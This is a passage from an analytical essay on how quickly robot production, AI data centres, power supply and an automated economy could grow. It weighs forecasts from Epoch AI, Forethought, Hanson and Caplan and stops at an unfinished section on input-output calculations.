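Chinese companies have a better record of actual production. AgiBot had made 10,000 humanoids in total by the end of March 2026 and 20,000 by September, a rate of roughly 20,000 a year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). But factories can be partly idle when there are too few buyers. The Chinese company UBTECH could make more than 6,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2025, and it sold 1,079 full-size ones that year.

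### From 50,000 robots a year to 10 million

Suppose manufacturers are making 50,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2026. Output has to grow 200-fold to reach 10 million, which takes 7.6 doublings. The table shows how long this takes at three doubling times. Ten and 16 months are the ends of Denain and Rivière's range for established products after a surge in demand, and 24 months is slightly longer than the doubling time of Amazon's robot fleet. The last two columns assume that each robot lasts three years and, generously, that it works around the clock at human speed.

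| Output doubles every | Time to reach 10 million a year | Date | Robots in use by then | Equivalent workers on 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 6.4 years | 2033 | 11 million | 46 million |
| 16 months | 10.2 years | 2037 | 15 million | 64 million |
| 24 months | 15.3 years | 2042 | 19 million | 78 million |

Slower growth leaves more robots in use when output reaches 10 million a year, because manufacturers have spent longer producing at nearly that rate. Reaching that output also takes almost nine years longer.

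About 50 million Americans work in transport, food service, production, healthcare support and construction. In the fastest case, the robots in use in 2033 could supply nearly as many hours of work as all these workers combined. If each robot worked only 40 hours a week, they would match fewer than a quarter of these workers.

Billions of people do physical work, and matching the hours of two billion of them would take about 480 million robots working around the clock. If each robot lasted three years, owners would need 160 million new ones a year just to replace those that wore out. Getting from 10 million a year to 160 million would take four more doublings, which means another three years at the fastest of these rates and eight at the slowest.

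Market forecasters expect growth close to the middle row. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, so shipments would double about every 14 months from 50,000 in 2026. Bank of America expects 1.2 million in 2030, up from an estimated 90,000 in 2026.

Reaching Denain and Rivière's ranges would require much faster growth. Output would have to double every 8 to 10 months to reach 1.5–3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and every 6 or 7 months to reach 5–10 million. Humanoid production is growing about that fast in 2026, but from a very small base. Whether that growth could continue for four more years depends largely on when robots become useful enough to start a surge in demand. If that happened in 2030 instead of 2027, reducer makers would have had more time to expand under their existing plans, but most of the new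 factories would still have to be built.

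## The buildings, chips and power digital workers need

A digital worker without a robot still uses part of a data centre, and people build data centres largely by hand. Even an economy with only desk work could therefore add digital workers no faster than someone could build data centres to run them.

### How many workers fit in one data centre

Developers plan the largest new sites to draw about a gigawatt, or a million kilowatts. Binder's figures allow a simple estimate of how many digital workers such a site could hold. An eight-chip server draws about 12 kilowatts and can perform about 3 × 10^16 operations a second. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, the server can run 30 minds at once. These minds work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so they do the work of about 130 people. A one-gigawatt site can power 83,000 of these servers,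 equivalent to about 11 million workers, which is more than the 8.7 million people in US production occupations. At $425,000 per server, including its share of the building, the site would cost $35 billion.

The least certain number is the computing power needed to match the human brain. Binder takes it from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which compares four methods of estimating it. Carlsmith concludes in a summary, *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, but the plausible range runs from 10^13 to 10^17.

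Binder also assumes the chips run at top speed, which they rarely reach. Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used to serve its models in late 2025, equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s, performed about 10^25 operations a day. This is roughly a sixteenth of what Binder's figures would allow, partly because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The table shows both versions and gives the cost per worker at the lower speed.

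| Operations a second to match a brain | Workers per gigawatt at top speed | At a sixteenth of top speed | Cost per worker at the lower speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.1 billion | 70 million | $510 |
| 10^14 | 110 million | 7 million | $5,100 |
| 10^15 | 11 million | 700,000 | $51,000 |
| 10^16 | 1.1 million | 70,000 | $510,000 |
| 10^17 | 110,000 | 7,000 | $5.1 million |

At $30 an hour, a full-time worker costs about $60,000 a year. In the middle row, the hardware would pay for itself in about ten months, before electricity. In the bottom two rows, hardly any employer would buy it. Restrepo's range for the brain, 10^16 to 10^18, lies entirely at that end of the table, so the case for cheap digital workers depends on the brain needing less computation than he assumes, or on software that does the same work with less.

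Robots would need data centres as well. Binder assumes that their controllers run remotely and that each needs as much computation as a brain. Even at top speed, the 480 million robots that could match the hours of two billion people would need 16 million servers and 190 gigawatts of power. All the world's data centres now have a capacity of 120 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). Binder's estimate may be far too high for light work, since today's robot controllers are much smaller than a brain.

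### What current agents use

Another estimate starts from the computing today's agents need to do an hour of human work, rather than from the brain. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers on OpenAI's hardware comes to about 15 per chip. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site with 667,000 chips in Binder's servers would support about 10 million workers, with a range from 560,000 to more than 400 million. An estimate based only on the tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's software tasks gives 3 to 33 million.

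Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, which would mean 5.8 million digital workers at the same site. This estimate also relies on METR's experiments, so it isn't independent support.

These numbers are close to Binder's 11 million, but only by coincidence. Epoch AI calculates that the same hardware could run only about 100,000 minds if a brain needs 10^15 operations a second. Current agents get through far more tasks than that many minds would because they use much less computation per task, but they can do only some of the tasks a person can.

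Hard tasks probably cost more than these estimates suggest. Epoch AI estimated that, at 2025 prices, GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At that rate, the $2,400 worth of agents that the median OpenAI researcher used each day in October 2026 would buy 30 to 300 working days of human labour. It is hard to believe that each researcher was getting the output of even 30 extra people, so newer agents on longer tasks must cost much more per useful hour, or do a lot of work that nobody uses.

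The number of digital workers per gigawatt is rising quickly for any fixed level of ability. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Newer chips also suit agents better. Epoch AI reports that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But users tend to use the savings for more demanding work. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that an agent's task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

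### From empty land to a running site

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), using Epoch AI's data, gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years.

The start of construction is easier to date than the end, because satellite images don't show work done under a roof. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is visibly missing. During those months, workers fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Because the 150 days are assumed, the data can't show whether this indoor work is speeding up or slowing down. A shortage of electricians would cause much of its delay during this stage.

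Tom's Hardware reports that the combined capacity of 93 large AI sites, which the IEA has tracked by satellite, rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years. Capacity doubled at least every eight months, while Amazon's robot fleet took about 21 months to double. The sites should reach 50 gigawatts when complete.

Many projects are late. The satellite analysis firm SynMax judged that about 40% of the US sites due for completion in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late, though the companies deny it (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*). Another research firm, Sightline Climate, expected 30–50% of the US data centres planned for 2026 to be delayed or cancelled. Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts for the year, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction (TechSpot, 2026).

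A three-month delay on a two-year project slows growth only modestly. The missing 11 gigawatts have more to do with announcements, since developers often announce a site before they have the power or equipment for it.

### Waiting for electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That is an average draw of 55 gigawatts, less than half their capacity. In April the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, and in November its World Energy Outlook raised this to about 1,000, or around 3% of world demand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency lowered its outlook to allow for shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. The projection therefore partly reflects how fast suppliers can expand, and demand for AI could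 be much higher.

The world can generate an extra 515 terawatt-hours, but getting power to a particular field in Texas is harder. The table lists the waits reported by IEA (2026) alongside the build times above.

| What the site needs | Typical wait | What is mainly scarce |
|---|---|---|
| The building itself | 1 to 3.6 years | Equipment and hands |
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places | Permission and power lines |
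| Transformers | 2–3 years | Machines |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Machines |
| Output from a new chip or memory factory | About 2 years | Machines |

Developers can finish a site in two years despite a ten-year queue for a grid connection because they choose places that already have one, such as old factories, or buy out someone who does. The supply of such places is limited. *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, published in Italy's Panorama, reports that a data centre takes two or three years, a high-voltage line or substation about twice as long, and some plans to expand the grid 10 to 15 years.

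Texas shows how hard it is to tell real demand from speculation. Large electricity users, mostly data centres, were waiting to connect 63 gigawatts in December 2024 and over 230 gigawatts in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Most of these projects will presumably never be built, but the grid operator still has to study how each serious one would affect the network.

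Part of this wait is for permission to connect rather than for materials. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, are stalled in connection queues worldwide, and estimates that reforms could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect. Some grid operators now require larger deposits or connect the projects that are ready first. Others offer faster connections to sites that agree to use less power when the grid is short. Digital workers could also shorten connection studies, which are desk work, if regulators accepted the results, but they could not string the power lines.

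Many US developers want to avoid the queue by generating power on site with gas. *The IEA Weighs in* (2026), by a former US State Department official who reviewed the agency's previous AI report, puts proposed onsite power at 70 gigawatts, of which 5.6 were under construction. An AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so a site that relies on its own gas plant has to build 30–70% more generating capacity than it needs, and usually batteries too. Gas turbines are also in short supply. Orders rose 70% in 2025, but turbine makers have been cautious about building more factories, which is reasonable if they suspect that the boom will end before the factories pay off.

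### Packaging and memory

An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the two on a single base. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into processors. AI companies could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers. Other buyers used so little packaging and memory that getting much more of either required new factories.

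Using industry estimates, Epoch AI calculates that packaging capacity rose nearly fivefold in two years, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Supply is still short of demand, but TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites a forecast that the shortfall at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates packaging, would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to 10% by the end of the year.

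Memory has become the tighter limit. High-bandwidth memory takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and each new generation of chips uses more of it. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. It expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

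Until then, memory makers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year. Two years' worth of those servers would run about 540 million digital workers on Binder's figures, or 35 million at the speeds chips actually reach. This fits Li and Bye's estimate of tens to hundreds of millions of agents, as expected, since they also started from memory supply.

In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Epoch AI expects processor wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) already described a shortage of TSMC's advanced wafers, with rental prices rising even for chips almost two generations old. Chip factories also depend on helium for cooling, and war in the Middle East has disrupted supply from Qatar, which used to provide about a third of the world's helium.

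These shortages can lead AI companies to ration their services. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying users were running into usage limits and outages because the company didn't have enough servers. It is unclear whether chips would still hold back a fully automated economy, since it could devote far more of its output to making them.

### Money and local consent

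People in the industry disagree about whether money is a limit. The Information reported from a panel of executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies much smaller than Microsoft or Google, that capital, not computing, was becoming the main bottleneck. It cited an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost as much as $50 billion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at one large project. Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since committed about $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic to lease, and another $15.2 billion for buildings with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part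 of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the chip debt, but 8.5% on $4.5 billion that had no such guarantee.

These loans suggest that a gigawatt costs about $35 billion for chips and $11 billion for the building. The total of about $46 billion is in line with the IEA's $40–50 billion and somewhat above the $35 billion from Binder's figures.

The Anthropic case is good evidence that money was available in 2026, but not that it will stay available. The IEA expects data centres to need $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030. According to Epoch AI, the largest technology companies were on course by the third quarter of 2026 to invest more than their operations bring in, so further growth depends on lenders. If AI revenue disappointed lenders, the memory shortage might end quickly for lack of buyers.

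A town that doesn't want a data centre may refuse it even if offered more money. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes local resistance at two of the seven sites of Stargate, a $500 billion programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, and the Michigan site faces opposition. Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals* reports that the incoming governor of Texas wants to pause new data centre approvals across the state until it has stricter rules.

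### Electricians and other trades

Reports of a labour shortage most often cite an estimate that the United States needs 349,000 extra construction workers in 2026. It comes from Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association that lobbies for construction firms and is running a $115 million training academy with Meta. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) points out that the estimate covers all US construction, not just data centres. It equals about 5% of the official count of 6.4 million construction and extraction workers in May 2025.

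News reports also misuse official figures. ABC Money's *The Real AI Shortage Isn’t Engineers—It’s Electricians* (2026) cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics for a shortage of 81,000 electricians a year. The bureau's figure is the number of job openings it projects, many of them to replace electricians who retire or change occupation. Employers fill most such openings through normal hiring. Official employment figures do not show how many electricians work on data centres, because the bureau sorts workers by occupation and industry, not by what they are building.

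Wages are better evidence of a labour shortage than forecasts of need, since employers who are short of workers have to offer more. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reports that data centre jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work, roughly $40 an hour instead of $30, according to Skillit, a company that matches tradespeople with contractors. It also cites a 2026 survey by another contractors' association and a training body, in which 58% of construction firms said data centres were increasing competition for workers and 36% said data centres made vacancies harder to fill. Skillit and the association both have a stake in the subject, but a pay gap of around a third is plausible.

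Local shortages can be much worse. Near the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, a master electrician told CNBC that data centres paid at least three times what he could offer, and that he knew of a firm that had lost 42 workers in one day. According to ABC Money, a single project can need two to four times as many workers as some branches of the electricians' union have members. The extra workers have to come from elsewhere, and many electricians don't want to live in temporary housing far from home.

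Data centre owners can afford to pay construction workers more. If wages make up a third of the cost of the building, tripling them would add about $7 billion to a one-gigawatt site that costs $46 billion with its chips, an increase of about 15%. A smaller rise would cost far less than leaving tens of billions of dollars of chips idle. So the shortage of workers mostly affects people with less money. In Abilene, home builders report that houses cost more and take longer to finish.

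Developers can fill jobs by hiring workers away from housebuilding only while data centres employ a small share of tradespeople. That would no longer be enough if construction had to grow tenfold, and training an electrician takes about four years. Google is helping to pay for the training of 30,000 apprentices by 2030. The work on each site may also become more demanding. Workers have to install the cables and cooling pipes for each server rack, and by 2027 a rack the size of a refrigerator could weigh more than a pick-up truck and draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

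Robots have done little to relieve the shortage so far. Under30CEO mentions a pipefitting system that automates some of the hardest manual steps, but it is a single product for construction in general and doesn't show that robots are replacing crews on data centre sites. EC&M's *Opportunities and Obstacles in the AI Data Center Market*, from the electrical trade press, describes contractors responding with more training and by assembling equipment in factories before it goes to the site. Factory work should suit robots better, but people on site still have to connect the finished units and find the fault when one doesn't start.

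## Simple estimates and scenarios of an economy that copies its workers

AI data centres have grown so fast partly because they are a small part of a large economy. Their builders can outbid housebuilders for electricians and phone makers for processors. If the whole economy tried to grow that fast, it could not draw resources from other industries and would have to make all the extra workers, machines and factories itself. Several authors have estimated how quickly it could do so, using simple arithmetic or imagined futures. The most detailed of these futures is Hanson's economy of ems.

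### What ems would do all day

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that cheap brain emulations, or "ems", arrive while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. That order already looks wrong, but much of his reasoning about growth applies to any worker that runs on a computer. In his scenario, an employer trains one em for a job and then makes as many copies as there are computers to run them.

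In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that most ems would do desk jobs, such as engineering or finance, in virtual offices. Some would assemble or clean things, using robot bodies sized and shaped for the task. He expects wages to fall almost to the cost of running an em, so the economy would mostly produce what ems need to exist. In a comment on Econlib, he lists these needs as computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication.

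Those are mostly products of heavy industry. Binder estimated that a third of the work in such industries needs movement and manual dexterity. Most ems could therefore have desk jobs, but the rest of the economy would depend on the minority with bodies.

A faster mind needs a smaller body, because small limbs can move back and forth more quickly. Hanson calculates that an em running at 1,000 times human speed would feel natural in a body about a millimetre tall. If the same em used a human-sized arm that took one second to reach for a bolt, the wait would feel like about 17 minutes. But a millimetre-tall robot couldn't lift the bolt, so heavy work would go to larger bodies with slower minds. Hanson's example of a job for a slow em is running a supertanker. He also says that faster thinking alone should not do much for economic growth.

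Most ems would live in a few very dense, hot cities. Pipes would carry in a slurry of ice and carry out water close to boiling, and they would fill about half of each city's volume. Builders would put up modular buildings quickly and connect them into a lattice to resist the wind. The buildings would not last as long as ours, which makes sense if better designs appear every few months. Modules would also move much of the construction work into factories, where it is easier to automate, but somebody would still have to connect a large number of pipes on site.

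### Growth when computers supply the labour

Hanson worked out a growth model for such an economy in an earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Output depends on labour, computers, all other capital and the general level of technology. Before machine intelligence, people supply all the labour. Afterwards, computers can supply it too, and investors buy as many as are profitable. The steady growth rate is

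g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure how much output depends on human labour, other capital and computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. With these values, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

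Once machines can do all the labour, α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months.

Nearly all of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the formula would give only 4.3% a year, even with machines doing all the work. Hanson similarly writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that making workers as fast as needed could double or quadruple growth rates. The much larger increases come from workers who keep getting cheaper, and from the extra innovation when more people use and improve computers.

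This matters a lot for physical work, because a robot needs motors and gears as well as a computer. In one variation Hanson considers, people keep some jobs and a fifth of labour's original weight, and the economy doubles every 27 months. The table extends his formula to larger shares of physical work. In the last column, robots do that work and their bodies never get cheaper.

| Share of labour that needs a body | People do the physical work | Robots do it |
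|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| A fifth | 27 months | 22 months |
| A third | 34 months | 26 months |
| Two-thirds | 68 months | 42 months |

The last column is somewhat pessimistic. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If robot bodies halved in price every four years, an economy where two-thirds of the work is physical would double in 26 months instead of 42.

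The first column is too optimistic. Hanson's equation has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a shortage of physical workers slows growth but never stops it. With the lower elasticities that Jones and Tonetti prefer, output would eventually reach a ceiling. Hanson also assumes that new capital is ready to use the moment someone pays for it and never wears out. Copied software nearly fits that assumption, but a chip factory takes about two years to build.

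The results are also sensitive to the weights. Raising them by 20%, while keeping growth before machine intelligence about the same, cuts the doubling time afterwards from 18 months to less than six. In another version of the model, where technology improves as people gain experience in making things, reducing the weight on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, that version has no steady growth rate. The model shows that growth could be much faster if machines replaced labour, but it can't be used to predict whether the economy would double in six months or four years.

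### Where the one-month doubling time comes from

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses a doubling time of one month, far shorter than the 18 months in his growth model. He has two arguments for the shorter time.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimates that the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, another 60 times as fast. If the next era speeds up by a similar factor, he says, the economy will double in somewhere between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by his factors of 250 and 60 gives a longer time, between about three weeks and three months.

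Hanson's estimates of the economy's doubling time, based on this history, have varied a good deal. In a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range of one month to four years. The growth model paper cites his 1998 work for a median prediction that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, which did not happen. In the abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he writes that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

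In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has written about digital people (an idea similar to ems), calls this the main attempt he knows of to ask whether an even faster era might follow. There have been only two jumps in growth to learn from, and the figures for the first come from guesses about prehistoric populations. In a discussion titled *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one person who had written a paper on the subject doubted that elaborate mathematics could add much to verbal argument when the data are so bad. The past jumps are a reason not to dismiss another one, but they provide hardly any evidence about how large it would be.

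The other argument is about how quickly machines could copy themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own components in three days. A printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half took equally long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

But such a printer can't make its own motors or electronics, which come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. It would be more informative to know how long those factories, their suppliers and the power plants that supply them would take to produce a second set of everything, and we can learn very little about that from the printer's plastic brackets.

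Growth at this speed would also soon run into physical limits. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two. Two years of monthly doubling would multiply output about 17 million times. If power use grew at the same rate, starting from the 120 gigawatts of today's data centres, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth after 21 months. Hanson expects em hardware to use far less energy per calculation, so the economy could grow faster than its power supply, but it would still need an extraordinary number of buildings and pipes.

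### Caplan's bottlenecks

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, calls the one-month doubling time the book's craziest claim. In his review on Econlib, he argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth. Zoning rules alone might be enough, and even the most welcoming governments regulate much else. Natural resources and good locations would run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

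In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says one could have made the same argument against the shift from foraging to farming, or from farming to industry. Obstacles delayed those eras but did not prevent them. He accepts that regulation would delay the em economy too, and says the book is mainly about what happens after somebody overcomes the obstacles. The first city or nation to do so might quickly dominate the world, which would be a strong incentive to try.

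Caplan replies on Econlib that doubling the economy every month would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", not just one set. He puts the odds of such growth at one in a million even if ems exist, and predicts that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him. In a shorter summary there, he says the world economy will never double even annually.

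According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models can predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. But he doubts that the models apply, since nobody designed them for such a situation.

Caplan's objection is more convincing against an economy that doubles in months than against one that doubles in years. Hanson's reply deals well with political obstacles, because competition between governments could remove many of them, but it doesn't address the time it takes to build things. Moving from farming to industry took a few centuries, which left time to dig canals and sink mines. An economy that doubles every month also has to double its mines, power lines and chip factories every month, and each of these now takes years to build.

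Caplan offers no calculation to support his claim that the economy will never double in a year. Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months, and the capacity of large AI sites has doubled at least every eight months. Those industries were small or could take resources from others, so a whole economy might not be able to grow as fast. But their growth shows that the existence of regulations and shortages isn't enough to rule out annual doubling. Ruling it out would require identifying a particular bottleneck and estimating how long it would take to ease.

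### When a robot pays for itself

A simpler way to estimate growth is to compare the cost of a robot with the value of its work. Forethought imagines that humanoid robots able to do any physical job become available tomorrow. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot produces three times as much as the labourer because it works day and night, and AI doubles that again by directing it as well as the best workers, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

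Binder's estimate of six weeks assumes almost the same value of work, about $260,000 a year, but a price of only $30,000.

A payback time of five months or six weeks means that one owner could use a robot's earnings to buy another in that time, if a factory has one to sell at the market price. If every owner tried to do this, robot makers and the companies that supply their gears, motors and steel would have to build new factories, so the total number of robots would not necessarily double that quickly.

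A robot's market price includes only a small part of the cost of those factories, because a factory that lasts ten years spreads its cost over ten years of robots. Forethought reasons that if the number of robots has to double in one year, the economy has to pay for the whole factory within that year, so this part of the robot's cost rises tenfold. With a doubling time of two years, it rises fivefold.

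The effect on doubling time depends on how much of a robot's price pays for factories and machinery. Forethought doesn't give that share, so the table applies Forethought's rule to several possible shares. The doubling time is how long a robot takes to do enough work to cover the full cost of another robot, including the new factory space.

| Share of the price that pays for factories | $100,000 robot | $30,000 robot |
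|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| A quarter | 14 months | 7 months |
| Half | 19 months | 9 months |
| All | 24 months | 13 months |

Forethought estimates a doubling time of one to two years at this stage, which fits the results for the $100,000 robot well. The cheaper robot still gives faster growth, but its advantage shrinks from more than threefold to about twofold because the factories now account for a large part of the doubling time.

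Forethought then supposes that human thinking, such as design and management, accounts for half the cost of making a robot. If AI did that work almost free, the robot would cost half as much, and Forethought halves the doubling time to about a year or less. Under Forethought's own rule, however, the doubling time would fall by less than half, because faster doubling makes the factories more expensive again. For the $100,000 robot, doubling times of 14 to 24 months would fall to 10 to 17 months. About a year is still a reasonable estimate if thinking is half the cost.

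Even these longer estimates leave out some costs. Building quickly usually costs more, and it may be impossible to build a complex factory in a few weeks at any price. The estimates also value a robot's work at today's wages. That is probably realistic for the first million robots, but hundreds of millions would compete for the same jobs and drive pay down. Robots would also get cheaper because robots would be making them, so prices would become a worse and worse guide to how fast the stock of robots could physically grow.

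### Dividing output by capital

Forethought puts more weight on a second method, which estimates how long factories take to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The research note gives these figures in billions, but they only make sense in trillions.) If all that output consisted of new factories and machines, manufacturers could replace all their buildings and equipment in about two years.

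The estimated doubling time of two years is too short, because complex factories can take more than a year to build. The estimate also leaves out the cost of human labour, which Forethought puts very roughly at half of all costs. But robots would be cheaper than people, and automated factories could run day and night. AI could also run the same factories better, cutting the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Forethought's final estimate is roughly one year or less.

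This method has the advantage of starting from real factories, but its result depends heavily on the adjustments. Running day and night would add little output at steelworks, oil refineries and chip plants, which already do so. The improvement from better management is a guess based on Forethought's estimates of the gains from having AI direct human workers, which were already generous.

Manufacturing also depends on capital that belongs to other industries. A car plant buys electricity, ore and transport, which its value added excludes. If the number of factories doubled while the number of mines and power stations stayed the same, many of the new factories would stand idle. Power stations and railways are expensive relative to the value they add each year, so including them should lengthen the doubling time. Economists can trace these purchases industry by industry with an input-output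 table.

Forethought's two summaries of its findings don't quite agree on how long the number of robots might at first take to double. The estimate is something like a year in the main text and a few years in the appendix, which notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times of high demand. The longer estimate fits past growth in robots better, since the world's stock last took six years to double, and even Amazon's fleet took about 21 months.

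### Faster doubling as robots get cheaper

Later doublings could be quicker, because robots would probably get cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. Economists call this relationship an experience curve. Forethought collects estimates of how many times production has to double before the cost halves:

- 1 to 2.5 times for hardware industries
- 2 to 10 for energy and for agriculture
- about 3 for the economy as a whole
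- 0.2 for computer chips, which are a famous exception
- 1 for robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data

Forethought assumes that when the cost of making robots halves, their number grows twice as fast. It expects the cost to halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, the next three three months each, and so on. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. If the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, the limit would be ten years, and if it doubled after each one, the limit would be two.

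Forethought expects energy to limit this growth. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each drew 100 watts, about as much as a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, or about 12,000 per person. That is a billion times the 100,000 humanoids Forethought starts from. If the experience curve held over that range, the doubling time would fall from one year to a few days on the cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the aggressive one.

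A robot population that doubles in under a second is impossible, which suggests that the method fails well before that point. One problem is that costs can fall without build times falling. A manufacturer can halve the cost of a gear by wasting less steel or making gears in larger batches, but neither gets the next gear factory built any sooner. Experience curves are good evidence that robots would become cheaper, but much weaker evidence that factories could reproduce themselves in days.

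### Fruit flies and rats

Forethought estimates a limit on how fast robots could double by looking at how fast organisms reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can act on what they sense. A fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks. Forethought takes a doubling time of days or weeks as a reasonable upper bound on the speed of robot growth.

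These examples show that no law of physics prevents a fairly complicated machine from reproducing in days. A fly contains sensors, muscles and a controller, and it assembles all of them in a week at room temperature. Small things are also generally quicker to build, which is why Forethought expects the fastest growth to come from nanotechnology, meaning machines that build structures on a very small scale.

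But a fruit fly hatches on rotting fruit, surrounded by sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. The flies soon run out of fruit because the orchard doesn't double when they do. To keep doubling, robots would also have to double the mines, refineries, chip factories and power plants that supply them. A fairer comparison would be the time it takes a bare field to become an orchard full of flies, which is years.

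Flies also make only more flies, whereas the machines Forethought has in mind would have to produce everything in a modern economy. Forethought recognises part of this problem, noting that nobody can write instructions that a fruit fly would follow. Flies and rats may therefore be relevant to what is possible after a long period of technological progress, but they have almost no bearing on the first decade of growth, when robots would have motors, gearboxes and circuit boards much like today's, made in the same kinds of factories.

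## Input-output calculations of the fastest possible growth

The number of robots can grow only as fast as the mines, refineries and power stations that supply them, and input-output tables record what each of these industries needs from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, he was right to within a couple of percentage points. At about the same time, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Economists can combine these methods to estimate how quickly an automated economy could copy itself.

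### An economy of machines and energy

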